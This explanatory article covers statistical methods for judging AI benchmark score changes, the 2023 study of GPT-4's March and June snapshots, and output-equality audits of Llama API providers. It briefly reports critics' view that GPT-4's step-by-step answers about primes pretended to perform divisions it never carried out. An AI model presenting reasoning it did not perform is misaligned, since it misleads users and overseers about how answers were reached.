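# Statistically significant changes in AI test scores and predictions of performance on new tasks

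## Two questions that a changed score raises

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of large language models (LLMs), which write text in response to a prompt, run benchmarks to compare different models and to compare each new version of a model with its predecessor. They usually report the result as accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

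When a new version's accuracy differs from the old one's, the two questions are whether chance could explain the difference and whether the difference will hold on untested tasks. Chance affects the score because a different selection of questions would have given a somewhat different result, and because most LLMs choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same questions can come out differently. Statisticians have standard tools for judging whether a difference exceeds that noise. Applying the result to untested tasks requires a further argument about how those tasks relate to the tested ones.

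Evaluators have often neglected even the question of whether a score changed by chance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, observed that the industry prints the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is statistically significant. Miller's remedy, taken from the design of experiments in other sciences, starts with an assumption about where benchmark questions come from.

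### A benchmark as a sample

Suppose that the n questions in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger set that nobody has written down. Miller calls this imaginary set a super-population; "question population" is a plainer name for it. A model has some true accuracy p over the whole population, and its score on the n questions is an estimate of p. The typical distance between the estimate and the true value, arising from sampling alone, is the standard error. For independent questions with answers that score either 1 or 0, it equals

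√(p(1−p)/n).

The variance of a single right-or-wrong score is p(1−p), which is largest when the model gets half the questions right. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has 164 problems, so a model with a true accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning, has 5,000 problems, so a model with a true accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 0.7 points.

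That figure reflects both luck in which questions ended up in the benchmark and luck in which answer the model happened to give to each. Asking every question several times and averaging the results reduces only the second kind. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population of questions. Two attempts per question then cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four attempts cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions and shrinks only when more questions are added.

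The formula also understates the standard error when a benchmark's questions come in groups. In DROP, a reading test, many questions concern the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss several. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real data from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in many languages.

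Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, do without the imaginary population. They treat the benchmark as a finite list of questions and estimate a model's accuracy on that list by asking it only some of them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed list, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from selecting the questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.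 An analyst who says that a score "really" changed therefore has to specify which accuracy they mean. Someone who wants to know how well a model does algebra in general, rather than on a particular thousand problems, needs generalized accuracy.

The framework's weak point is its assumption of a random draw. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that benchmark authors often collect whatever existing material is convenient. The population is then best thought of as the material that further collecting by the same method would have produced, which may be much narrower than the benchmark's title suggests.

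### What a significance test can establish

In an invented example, a developer runs two versions of a model on the same 1,000 school algebra problems. The old version solves 800 and the new version solves 850, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The new version solves 90 problems that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one solved. Each of these 130 problems, on which the two versions get different results, is a flip.

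The null hypothesis is that the two versions have the same true accuracy on the population of algebra problems. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The standard error is calculated from the flips in a question-by-question paired comparison, and is √((0.130 − 0.05²)/1,000), or 1.13 points. The 5-point gap is more than four times the standard error, and the p-value is about 1 in 100,000. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

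A confidence interval gives more information than a significance test alone. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 2.8 to 7.2 points. It contains roughly the values of the true change that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject, and it excludes zero. The "95%" describes the method. If an analyst computed many such intervals under valid assumptions, about 95% of them would contain the true value. The interval is for the average change over the population of algebra problems. A range for the gain on one further benchmark would be a prediction interval, which requires different data.

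A significance test can find a change where there is none (a Type I error) or miss a real one (a Type II error). The significance level sets how often the first error occurs when there is no change. Power is the probability of detecting a true change of a given size, and it depends heavily on that size and on the number of questions. If the new version's true gain were 1 point, with flips as frequent as before, a test on 1,000 problems would give a significant result only about one time in seven, so a nonsignificant result would be weak evidence that the new version had not improved.

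*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of these quantities. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that nothing changed. A significant result can also be unimportant, because a very large sample can make a trivial difference significant.

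Greenland and colleagues make a less familiar point that matters most for benchmarks. A p-value tests all the assumptions behind it, including that the questions were drawn at random and that results were not reported selectively, so a small value does not show which assumption failed. Suppose a developer compares two equally accurate versions on 20 independent benchmarks. The chance that at least one comparison is significant at the 0.05 level is 64%. If the developer publishes only that comparison, its p-value will wrongly appear to be evidence that the versions differ in accuracy.

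### Three claims about a new version

"The model has changed" can stand for claims of very different reach.

The weakest claim is that there has been an output shift, meaning that the two versions produce text with different probabilities for the same prompts. An output shift need not make either version better. The new version might use more words to give correct answers, or it might start solving 65 algebra problems and stop solving 65 others, leaving its accuracy unchanged.

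An accuracy shift is a difference between two versions in the expected share of correct answers on one question population. Let S be the tested population, and let d(q) be the new version's expected score on question q minus the old version's. The average of d(q) over S is Δ_S, and its interval estimate is 2.8 to 7.2 points. If the scoring stays the same, an accuracy shift on S implies an output shift on S, because two versions with identical distributions of text would earn the same average score.

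Most users care about the claim for new tasks, meaning tasks from some other population T. The average of d(q) over T is Δ_T. The value of Δ_S implies nothing about Δ_T, because the test data contain only scores on questions from S and do not constrain d(q) for questions outside S.

Suppose that T consists of questions about the terms of commercial contracts, and that the new version's true accuracy on this population is 57%, down from 60% for the old version. Perhaps the extra training in calculation made the model less careful in reading long documents. Then Δ_S is about +5 points and Δ_T is −3 points for the same pair of versions. The algebra test was sound, but it measured only the change in accuracy on algebra.

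A larger algebra test would not reveal the 3-point loss on contracts. With 4,000 problems and the same rates of success and failure, the interval for Δ_S narrows to between 3.9 and 6.1 points; with 100,000 problems, it narrows to between 4.8 and 5.2. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, larger pools of questions and tighter intervals improve the estimate of performance on more items of the same kind, but not on other formats or under conditions of use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links the number of items to statistical power and their diversity to the breadth of the inferences they can support.

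The overall score on a diverse benchmark is an average that depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model's accuracy rises by 5 points on algebra and falls by 3 points on contracts. The overall score rises by 1 point if half the questions are algebra, but stays the same if three-eighths are. In the second case, an evaluator who reports only the total could correctly conclude that accuracy on the mixture did not change, even though a law firm and a tutoring company would both have noticed a difference.

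### How close two populations must be

Sometimes S and T overlap, and then Δ_S does constrain Δ_T. How tightly depends on the total variation distance between them, TV(S, T). This is the largest gap between the probability that S gives to some set of questions and the probability that T gives to the same set. It is 0 when the populations are identical and 1 when they have no questions in common. For scores between 0 and 1,

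|Δ_T − Δ_S| ≤ 2 · TV(S, T).

Turning S into T means moving TV(S, T) of probability from questions that are more common in S to questions that are more common in T. Each question's d(q) lies between −1 (the old version always right, the new one always wrong) and +1, so moving a unit of probability can change the average by at most 2.

If Δ_S is exactly 5 points, the bound guarantees some gain on T only if the distance is below 0.025, which means that S and T share more than 97.5% of their probability. Once the distance passes 0.525, the bound allows every value of Δ_T from −100 to +100 points, which is the full possible range. Algebra problems and contract questions have almost nothing in common, so their distance is close to 1.

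A "question" here includes its prompt, format, scoring rule and judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes an LLM benchmark as defining a distribution over all four. The same algebra problems with a different answer format, or with a different program grading the answers, belong to a different population, and d(q) may differ for them.

The bound describes the worst case, so its failure does not imply that gains will disappear. Two sets of algebra problems can have no problem in common and still require the same skill, in which case a gain on one will probably show up on the other. But that prediction rests on a belief about skills, or on past experience of how scores on the two sets move together, and not on the test on S.

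Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into two classes, which learns from one "source" distribution and then works on a different "target" distribution. They first showed that the target error is at most the source error, plus twice the total variation distance between the two distributions, plus a term for any difference in the correct labels between the two domains. They then explained that this bound is of little practical use because nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The distance is also too strict, since it counts every difference between the two distributions, including differences that could never affect the errors of the classifiers in question.

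Their refinement counts only the differences that matter to a chosen family of classifiers, specifically the sets of inputs on which two members of the family can disagree. A researcher can approximate a divergence of this sort by experiment: mix unlabelled inputs from source and target, and train a classifier to tell which is which. If it does no better than guessing, the domains look alike to that family. The refined bound reads

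target error ≤ source error + ½ · (estimated divergence) + (a sampling term) + λ,

where λ is the combined error, on both domains, of the single classifier in the family that does best on the two together.

Two of these quantities require information about the target. Estimating the divergence requires a sample of target inputs, but not their correct answers. λ depends on the correct answers, which are usually unavailable, so users of the theorem have to assume that λ is small. When it is large, Ben-David and colleagues conclude, training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier. The sampling term is a further problem for LLMs because it grows with the complexity of the family. For networks with billions of adjustable parameters, it would far exceed the other terms at any realistic sample size. For benchmark scores, the theorem is mainly useful for showing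 that a claim about T needs either data from T or an assumption about T.

One experiment suggests that unlabelled data from T can give a rough estimate of an LLM's accuracy on T. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) recorded how confident a model was in its answers on many tasks where they knew its accuracy. They trained a small predictor to estimate accuracy from the pattern of confidence, then applied it to other tasks whose correct answers they withheld. Across four models of that period, the predictions were on average about as good as checking the model's answers to 40 questions. That is useful for deciding whether a model can do a task at all, but far too coarse for detecting a change of 3 or 5 points, because with 40 questions and an accuracy near 50% the standard error is 8 points. No method they tried was reliable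 in every setting.

### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to define

Machine-learning researchers often call performance on T out-of-distribution performance. The phrase has a clear meaning in the classical setting, where a classifier learned from a known set of examples and the new inputs come from a different distribution. Its meaning is less clear for LLMs, because developers train them on enormous mixtures of text and many companies do not disclose what the mixtures contain. An outsider who writes a test meant to be novel cannot tell whether the training data included something like it.

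One response is to build a model whose training data are fully known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small LLM trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain no spelling mistakes. Misspelt words are therefore out-of-distribution for this model, and the researchers controlled the size of the shift by introducing typing errors into a chosen percentage of the words. The same definition would not work for a commercial LLM, which has presumably been trained on many examples of every common misspelling.

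Another response is to argue by analogy. *OODBench* (2026) presents a benchmark of pictures chosen to be unusual, for models that handle both images and text. It measures how far these pictures overlap with the training data of open-source models, and estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of those models have an overlap of no more than 5%. It uses this estimate to argue that the pictures are also out-of-distribution for closed models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. The argument is reasonable, but it generalises from open models to closed models that were not tested, and a company with a larger or different stock of images could be an exception.

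Open training data do not settle the question either, because overlap with the test can be hard to detect. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) searched the public training corpus of the Olmo models for "semantic duplicates", items with the same content as a test question in different words. Standard filters miss these because they compare strings of text. The corpus contained duplicates of 76% of a test set from the programming-contest site CodeForces and of every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

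They then trained models on such duplicates to measure the effect. Accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark, whose duplicates the models had not seen, rose by up to 22 points in controlled experiments and by 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of contamination. Most of the gain did not carry over to conceptually similar benchmarks. The size of the effect varied between benchmarks, so these figures can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. But the results follow the same pattern as the algebra example, without the outright loss on T. Δ_S was large and would have persisted on a fresh draw of questions from the same population, while Δ_T was mostly close to zero.

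Fu and colleagues avoided the difficulty by calling tasks "seen" or "unseen" according to whether their predictor had access to results on the task, leaving open what the LLMs had encountered in training. Defining new tasks by their distance from the benchmark's population has the same advantage, since anyone who can read the benchmark can check it. However, a task that is new relative to the benchmark may still be thoroughly familiar to the model. A high score on it would then show that the model does well on that task, without showing that anything it learned from S-like tasks transferred.

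## GPT-4's answers about prime numbers in March and June 2023

In mid-2023, many users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, believed that GPT-4, the stronger of its two models, had been getting worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. Outsiders could check because OpenAI let software developers choose between two dated copies, or snapshots, of the model, one from March and one from June. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the two snapshots' answers to the same questions, both for GPT-4 and for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, with the randomness in word choice set low.

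The original paper covered four tasks: recognising prime numbers, responding to sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. To test the first, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, one at a time, with an instruction to think step by step and then answer yes or no. As Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, or 488 correct answers against 12. The p-value for that difference has more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point, regardless of which numbers each version got right. Confino (2023) reported the result in the business magazine Fortune, under a headline about ChatGPT falling from 98% to 2% on a simple mathematics problem.

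All 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes.

### What a constant answer scores

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, which are whole numbers divisible by something other than 1 and themselves. They reported the results in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of the numbers prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. They interpreted this to mean that neither version could tell prime numbers from composite ones, and that the default answer had changed. GPT-3.5's default had changed in the opposite direction, from "composite" to "prime".

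A little algebra separates a default from an ability. Let h be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and f the share of composites that it wrongly calls prime. If primes make up a share w of the test, then

accuracy = w·h + (1 − w)·(1 − f).

A model that always answers "prime" has h = f = 1, because it calls every prime and every composite prime. It scores 100% on primes, 0% on composites and 50% on an even mix. A model that always answers "composite" scores 0%, 100% and 50%. When every number on the test is prime (w = 1), the score depends only on h, so the test can't distinguish a model that recognises primes from one that always answers "prime". The gap h − f measures how well a model's answers separate primes from composites. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model whose answers don't depend on the number. If a model switches from always answering "prime" to always answering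 "composite", h and f both fall from 1 to 0 and the gap stays at 0.

Chen and his co-authors revised their paper at the start of August, adding composites to the prime test and four new tasks. A comment under the newsletter post at AI as Normal Technology, apparently from one of its two authors, describes the revision as a response to their critique. On 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy went from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. (A table in the revised paper gives 49.6% for June, a discrepancy too small to matter here.)

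The June answers were very close to what a model would give if it always answered "composite". The model got 99.8% of the composites right and 2.4% of the primes, so h − f was about 2 points. If the March version got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84.0% overall, which makes h − f 68 points. That looks like a real ability to tell primes from composites, which the June version no longer showed.

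But the two groups had used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those, such as 16,450, end in an even digit or a 5 and can be recognized as composite without any division. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded these easy cases by using only products of two primes above 30. A crude rule would be to label a number composite if its last digit is even or 5, and prime otherwise. This rule gets every prime right and 67% of the composites that Chen's group sampled from, for a total of 84%, but it gets none of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites right.

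| Percentage correct | Primes | All composites, 1,000 to 20,000 | Composites with no factor below 30 | Even mix of primes and all composites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Always "composite" | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Last-digit rule | 100 | 67 | 0 | 84 |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6 | about 70 | near 0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4 | 99.8 | near 100 | 51.1 |

The match between the March version and the last-digit rule shows that a score of 84% required very little knowledge of primes, but it doesn't prove that the model followed the rule. One transcript in the revised paper also suggests that the model had little of this knowledge. Asked about 4,323, the March version claimed that dividing by 3 leaves a remainder (3 × 1,441 is exactly 4,323) and called the number prime.

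The proportion of primes in the test affects the results as much as the choice of composites does. About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. On numbers drawn at random from that range, the rates in the table imply an accuracy of about 73% for the March version and 89% for the June version. An evaluator who tested 1,000 such numbers would have found a highly significant improvement. The June version scores higher whenever primes make up less than about 24% of the test, simply because "composite" is then usually the right answer.

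The tiny p-value in the original paper was correct for the population of questions tested. Under that prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on primes had fallen by about 95 points. But recognising primes also means rejecting composites, and the test contained none. On an even mix of primes and composites, the change in accuracy could have been anything from a loss of 97.6 points to a gain of 2.4, depending on how accuracy on composites changed. Testing more primes would not have narrowed that range.

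The software vendor Klu (2026) still gives the original figures, not the revised ones, in a glossary entry on changes in model behaviour, where accuracy at identifying primes falls from 97.6% to 2.4%.

### The missing working

Chen's group offered their own explanation, that the June version had stopped following the prompt's chain-of-thought instruction, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. The March version wrote out the steps, and its responses averaged 638 characters. The June version's responses averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]". When the researchers removed the instruction and asked only for a yes or no, the March version's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 59.6%, while the June version's stayed at about 50%.

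Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the terse June answers but doubted that the model's written steps had ever done much to test whether a number was prime. In one March transcript, about the number 19,997, the model listed every prime it needed to try as a divisor, then wrote that none divided the number, without doing any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor called this pretending to run the procedure, though they accepted that the line between pretending and doing is blurry. Chen's group checked the March version's reasoning on eight randomly chosen numbers and found the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. They also published a second response about 19,997 in which the model wrote out a quotient for each divisor.

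The results on hard composites support the critics. A model that reliably carried out the divisions would have found the factors, but the March version almost never did. These results are better evidence than a few transcripts, which can't settle the question.

The evidence is different for one of the tasks added in the revision, which was to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually produces 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. On 500 of these questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and its average response shrank from 2,163.5 characters to 10. The June version mostly answered "one". Those answers scored only 35.2%, so a constant answer can't explain the March score, and GPT-4 could do this task in March.

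Without the step-by-step instruction, both versions answered directly, scoring 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The p-value for that difference is about 0.08 if the two runs are treated as separate samples. With the instruction, only the March version wrote out its working, and the gap was 48 points. This suggests that the June version no longer worked through the problem when told to, and there is no sign that its arithmetic had deteriorated.

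This doesn't establish that the June version could still have done the work. To find out, someone would have to find a prompt that made it write out the steps, then compare the two versions when both did so. Chen and colleagues compared only prompts with and without the standard instruction. In a talk that October, after the revision, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they still saw no evidence of a loss of capability, and added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring the capability out. They seem right about the evidence. Their claim about prompts is plausible, but establishing it for happy numbers would require the comparison described above.

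Their general reason for expecting the ability to survive is how companies build these models. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat. Its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which developers do regularly. An update between March and June would therefore be much more likely to alter behaviour than capabilities. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that fine-tuning after March might have included fewer primes and more composites, changing the model's default answer from "yes" to "no". This was speculation, since OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed.

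### Correct programs that counted as failures

For the code task, the researchers took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against a set of tests. They asked GPT-4 for only the code and submitted its answers unedited. LeetCode accepted 26 of the 50 answers in March and 5 in June, a fall from 52% to 10%.

The June version had started putting three backticks and the word "python" before its programs and three more backticks after them. Chat windows use these marks, part of a notation called Markdown, to display code neatly, but Python can't run them, so a model that solved all 50 problems and wrapped every solution this way would score zero. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the newer model was penalised for trying to be helpful, and the software engineer Simon Willison made a similar complaint about the backticks, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

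In the revised paper, the researchers removed everything except the code from the answers and submitted them again. The number of answers that passed stayed at 26 of 50 for March but rose from 5 to 35 (70%) for June, so 30 of the 45 June failures were due only to the extra text. June's pass rate was now 18 percentage points above March's, instead of 42 points below it.

These results don't show that GPT-4 had become better at programming either. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for 26 successes against 35. That test ignores the fact that both versions attempted the same problems, and a problem-by-problem comparison might give a smaller value. Still, 50 problems is a small sample, and easy problems from one website cover little of what programmers do.

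Formatting could also produce an apparent improvement. The researchers connected each model to LangChain, a software framework for building applications on LLMs, and asked it questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% between March and June, but this doesn't show that it became thirty times better at research. The researchers found that part of the increase occurred because the March version often failed to put its replies in the format the software required. In one case it had correctly answered that two politicians were both Democrats, but the software returned an error message instead.

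Chen's group came to see worse instruction-following as a primary cause of GPT-4's changes and tested it further. Compliance with an instruction to answer yes or no inside square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, because the June version capitalized the first letter of its bracketed answer. I would be wary of calling that a collapse in the ability to follow instructions, and the paper's other results also support some caution. On three simple editing instructions, such as adding a comma to each word, compliance changed by −2, +4 and −1 points. When the researchers combined two such instructions, it fell by as much as 24 points. The size of the decline depends on which instructions are tested, just as the result for primes depended on which numbers were tested.

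### When the behaviour is what matters

The changes can still do harm. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told VentureBeat in *Not just in your head* that a sudden change in a model's behaviour can "break your entire stack", meaning all the software a company has built on top of it. For a developer whose program passes GPT-4's output directly to Python, the fall from 52% to 10% is the relevant figure, and the reason for it can be sorted out afterwards. For someone who copies code out of a chat window by hand, the relevant figures are 52% and 70%. These two users have different scoring rules, so in effect they have different question populations.

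Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with this part, writing that it is little comfort to frustrated users that an ability still exists if their old prompts no longer bring it out. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that users were noticing old flaws as the novelty wore off. But he also asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

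Questions with no correct answer can show whether a model has changed. Chen and colleagues gave the models 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 offered an opinion on 97.6% of them in March and on 22.1% in June, when it tended to reply that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them in June, but 27% of its answers were different. To see how much of that was chance, the researchers put the questions to each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The March version gave different answers the second time on 2.8% of the questions and the June version on 7.0%, so randomness alone could not explain the 27%. This comparison detects an output shift without judging which answers are better, and formal tests of output shift are based on the same idea.

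## Auditing 31 Llama services for changes in their output

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the billions of numbers that determine what a model writes, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Most users instead pay a company to run the models, and their programs send it requests through an API (application programming interface). These companies have reasons to alter the model, and customers see only its replies. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, makes the model cheaper to run. A watermark biases the choice of words so the company can later recognise its own output.

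*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test that customers can use to check for shifts in output. The test allows for chance variation, as Chen's group did by questioning GPT-3.5 twice, but it has a known rate of false alarms.

### From two samples to a p-value

The auditor chooses some prompts and collects several completions of each from the service and from a reference, such as the published weights running on the auditor's own computer. The null hypothesis is that, for each prompt, the service is as likely as the reference to produce any given completion.

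Counting how often each completion appears would be hopeless. Llama 3 builds its text from 128,256 different tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the number of possible 50-token completions is astronomical. A small sample may not contain the same completion twice. The auditor therefore needs a kernel, a function k that takes two completions and returns a larger number the more alike they are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each source to similarity between them:

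MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)].

E is the average over random draws, y and y′ are two independent completions from the reference, and z and z′ are two from the service, all for the same prompt. If the reference and the service are identical, completions from different sources are on average as similar as completions from the same source, and the terms cancel. In practice, the auditor averages over the pairs in the two samples and then over the prompts.

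The kernel that Gao and her co-authors favour is the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two completions have the same token. Suppose that a prompt asks for 7 × 8. The reference writes "It is 56" half the time and "It is 54" the other half, while the service alternates at random between "That is 56" and "That is 54". Treat each word or number as one token. Two completions from the same source agree in three positions half the time and in two positions otherwise, which averages 2.5. A completion from each source agrees in two positions or one, which averages 1.5. The MMD is 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 2. (The paper rescales the kernel, so its MMDs are much smaller numbers.)

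An MMD estimated from samples is rarely exactly zero, even when nothing has changed, so the auditor has to find out how large it gets by chance. An auditor who can run the reference freely can draw two new samples from it, compute their MMD and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these simulated MMDs at least as large as the observed one.

Sometimes the auditor can't draw more reference samples, for instance when the reference is last month's version of a service. The auditor can then use a permutation test, which needs only the completions already collected. The auditor pools them, then repeatedly shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary, so the observed MMD should be similar to the MMDs of the shuffled groups.

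Very small samples can't produce a small p-value this way. Suppose the auditor has three copies of "It is 56" from the reference and three of "That is 56" from the service. There are 20 ways to split the six completions into two groups of three, and two of them (the actual split and its mirror image) separate the wordings perfectly. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, even though the samples have no completion in common. With four completions from each source, it would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

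### How the kernel defines a change

An auditor who cares only about right answers can use a kernel that equals 1 when both completions are correct and 0 otherwise. The MMD for a prompt is then the squared difference between the two sources' probabilities of answering it correctly. The table applies both kernels to three possible services, comparing each with the same reference, which answers 7 × 8 correctly half the time.

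| Replies from the service | Accuracy | MMD, Hamming kernel | MMD, correctness kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That is 56" or "That is 54", equally often | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Always "It is 56" | 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always "It is 54" | 0% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The service with the largest Hamming MMD has the same accuracy as the reference. The perfect service and the useless one have identical MMDs under both kernels, because the MMD is a squared distance and has no direction. Rejecting the hypothesis that two outputs are identical therefore can't show whether the service is better or worse, so the auditor has to grade the answers to find out.

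Even the correctness kernel tests for changes on individual prompts rather than a change in overall accuracy. It squares the difference on each prompt before averaging, so gains on some prompts don't cancel losses on others, as they would in a test of overall accuracy on shared questions. Two versions that solve the same number of algebra problems, but different ones, would have a positive MMD.

A kernel that equals 1 only for identical completions gives an MMD of zero only if the two distributions are the same, so with enough data it would reveal any difference. But exact matches are rare in long text, so this kernel can miss differences when there are few samples. In one of Gao's comparisons, with 25 prompts and about 10 completions per prompt, it detected 4-bit quantization 5% of the time, while the Hamming kernel detected it 93% of the time.

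The Hamming kernel's drawback is that it can miss differences between models, because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model writes "heads heads" or "tails tails" with equal probability, and another writes "heads tails" or "tails heads", also with equal probability. The Hamming MMD between them is zero, even though they never produce the same text.

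Many changes in wording don't matter to the reader. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". These sentences would have almost no similarity under the Hamming kernel. The paper's test instead converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and measures similarity by the angle between embeddings. The test can compare two versions of a model, or one model's responses before and after a change to the prompt.

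The test collects two lists of similarities, one between pairs of original responses and one between original and new responses. It measures the distance between the two lists, then shuffles the responses B times to estimate how large that distance gets by chance. If c shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B). Adding 1 to c and B keeps the p-value above zero. The researchers shuffle the responses rather than the similarities because each response contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent.

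Rauba and colleagues point out that the test can detect only differences that show up in the chosen similarity measure. It therefore depends on the quality of the embedding. If the embedding placed "give the drug" close to "do not give the drug", the test could miss a dangerous change.

### What the test catches in simulations

Gao's group first tested their method on changes they made themselves. They asked each model to continue short Wikipedia extracts in five languages for up to 50 tokens. Each test used 25 prompts and about 10 completions per prompt from each source. The reference model stored each weight in 32 bits (fp32), and the altered versions used 16, 8 or 4 bits or added a watermark. At a significance level of 0.05, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations. Its power was much lower for the 16-bit version (fp16).

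Power varied widely around the median. The test detected 8-bit quantization every time in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, but only 8% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter version, barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms. Power also depended on the language of the prompts. For the same 8-bit alteration, it was 11% with only English extracts and 100% with only French or only Spanish ones. An auditor who tested only in English would probably have found no evidence of a change.

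The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and tested it on the Wikipedia prompts, which are unrelated to programming. After one pass through the examples (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text was easier to detect.

An output shift can easily spread from one kind of task to another, because fine-tuning generally adjusts weights that the model uses for everything. But the test didn't measure whether the continuations had become better or worse, so we can't infer from it that an improvement in programming also spreads.

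### The audit of summer 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models offered by nine companies, for a total of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one company). They tested the two 8-billion-parameter models with Wikipedia extracts, 20 programming problems from HumanEval and 20 chatbot requests, and the two 70-billion-parameter models with Wikipedia extracts only. Each audit cost less than a dollar, even at the most expensive endpoint.

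Running a model in 16 bits is common and widely accepted, so they didn't want to flag a service for it. They compared each service with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights and counted a rejection only when both p-values were below the threshold. They repeated each test on several samples and flagged a service if at least half of the repetitions ended in rejection.

The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Some of the shifts were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, the output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. These results are from two months in 2024 and don't show what the companies serve now.

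The 20 endpoints that passed are not necessarily running unaltered models. The requirement that both comparisons reject makes the test less powerful, as does comparing characters instead of tokens, which was necessary because many APIs return only text. Under the audit's rules, the test almost never caught 8-bit quantization of Llama-3 8B, and caught it in Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Together AI passed on all four models even though it was one of only two companies that disclosed an optimization that could alter the output, in its case quantization. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not learn the results before publication.)

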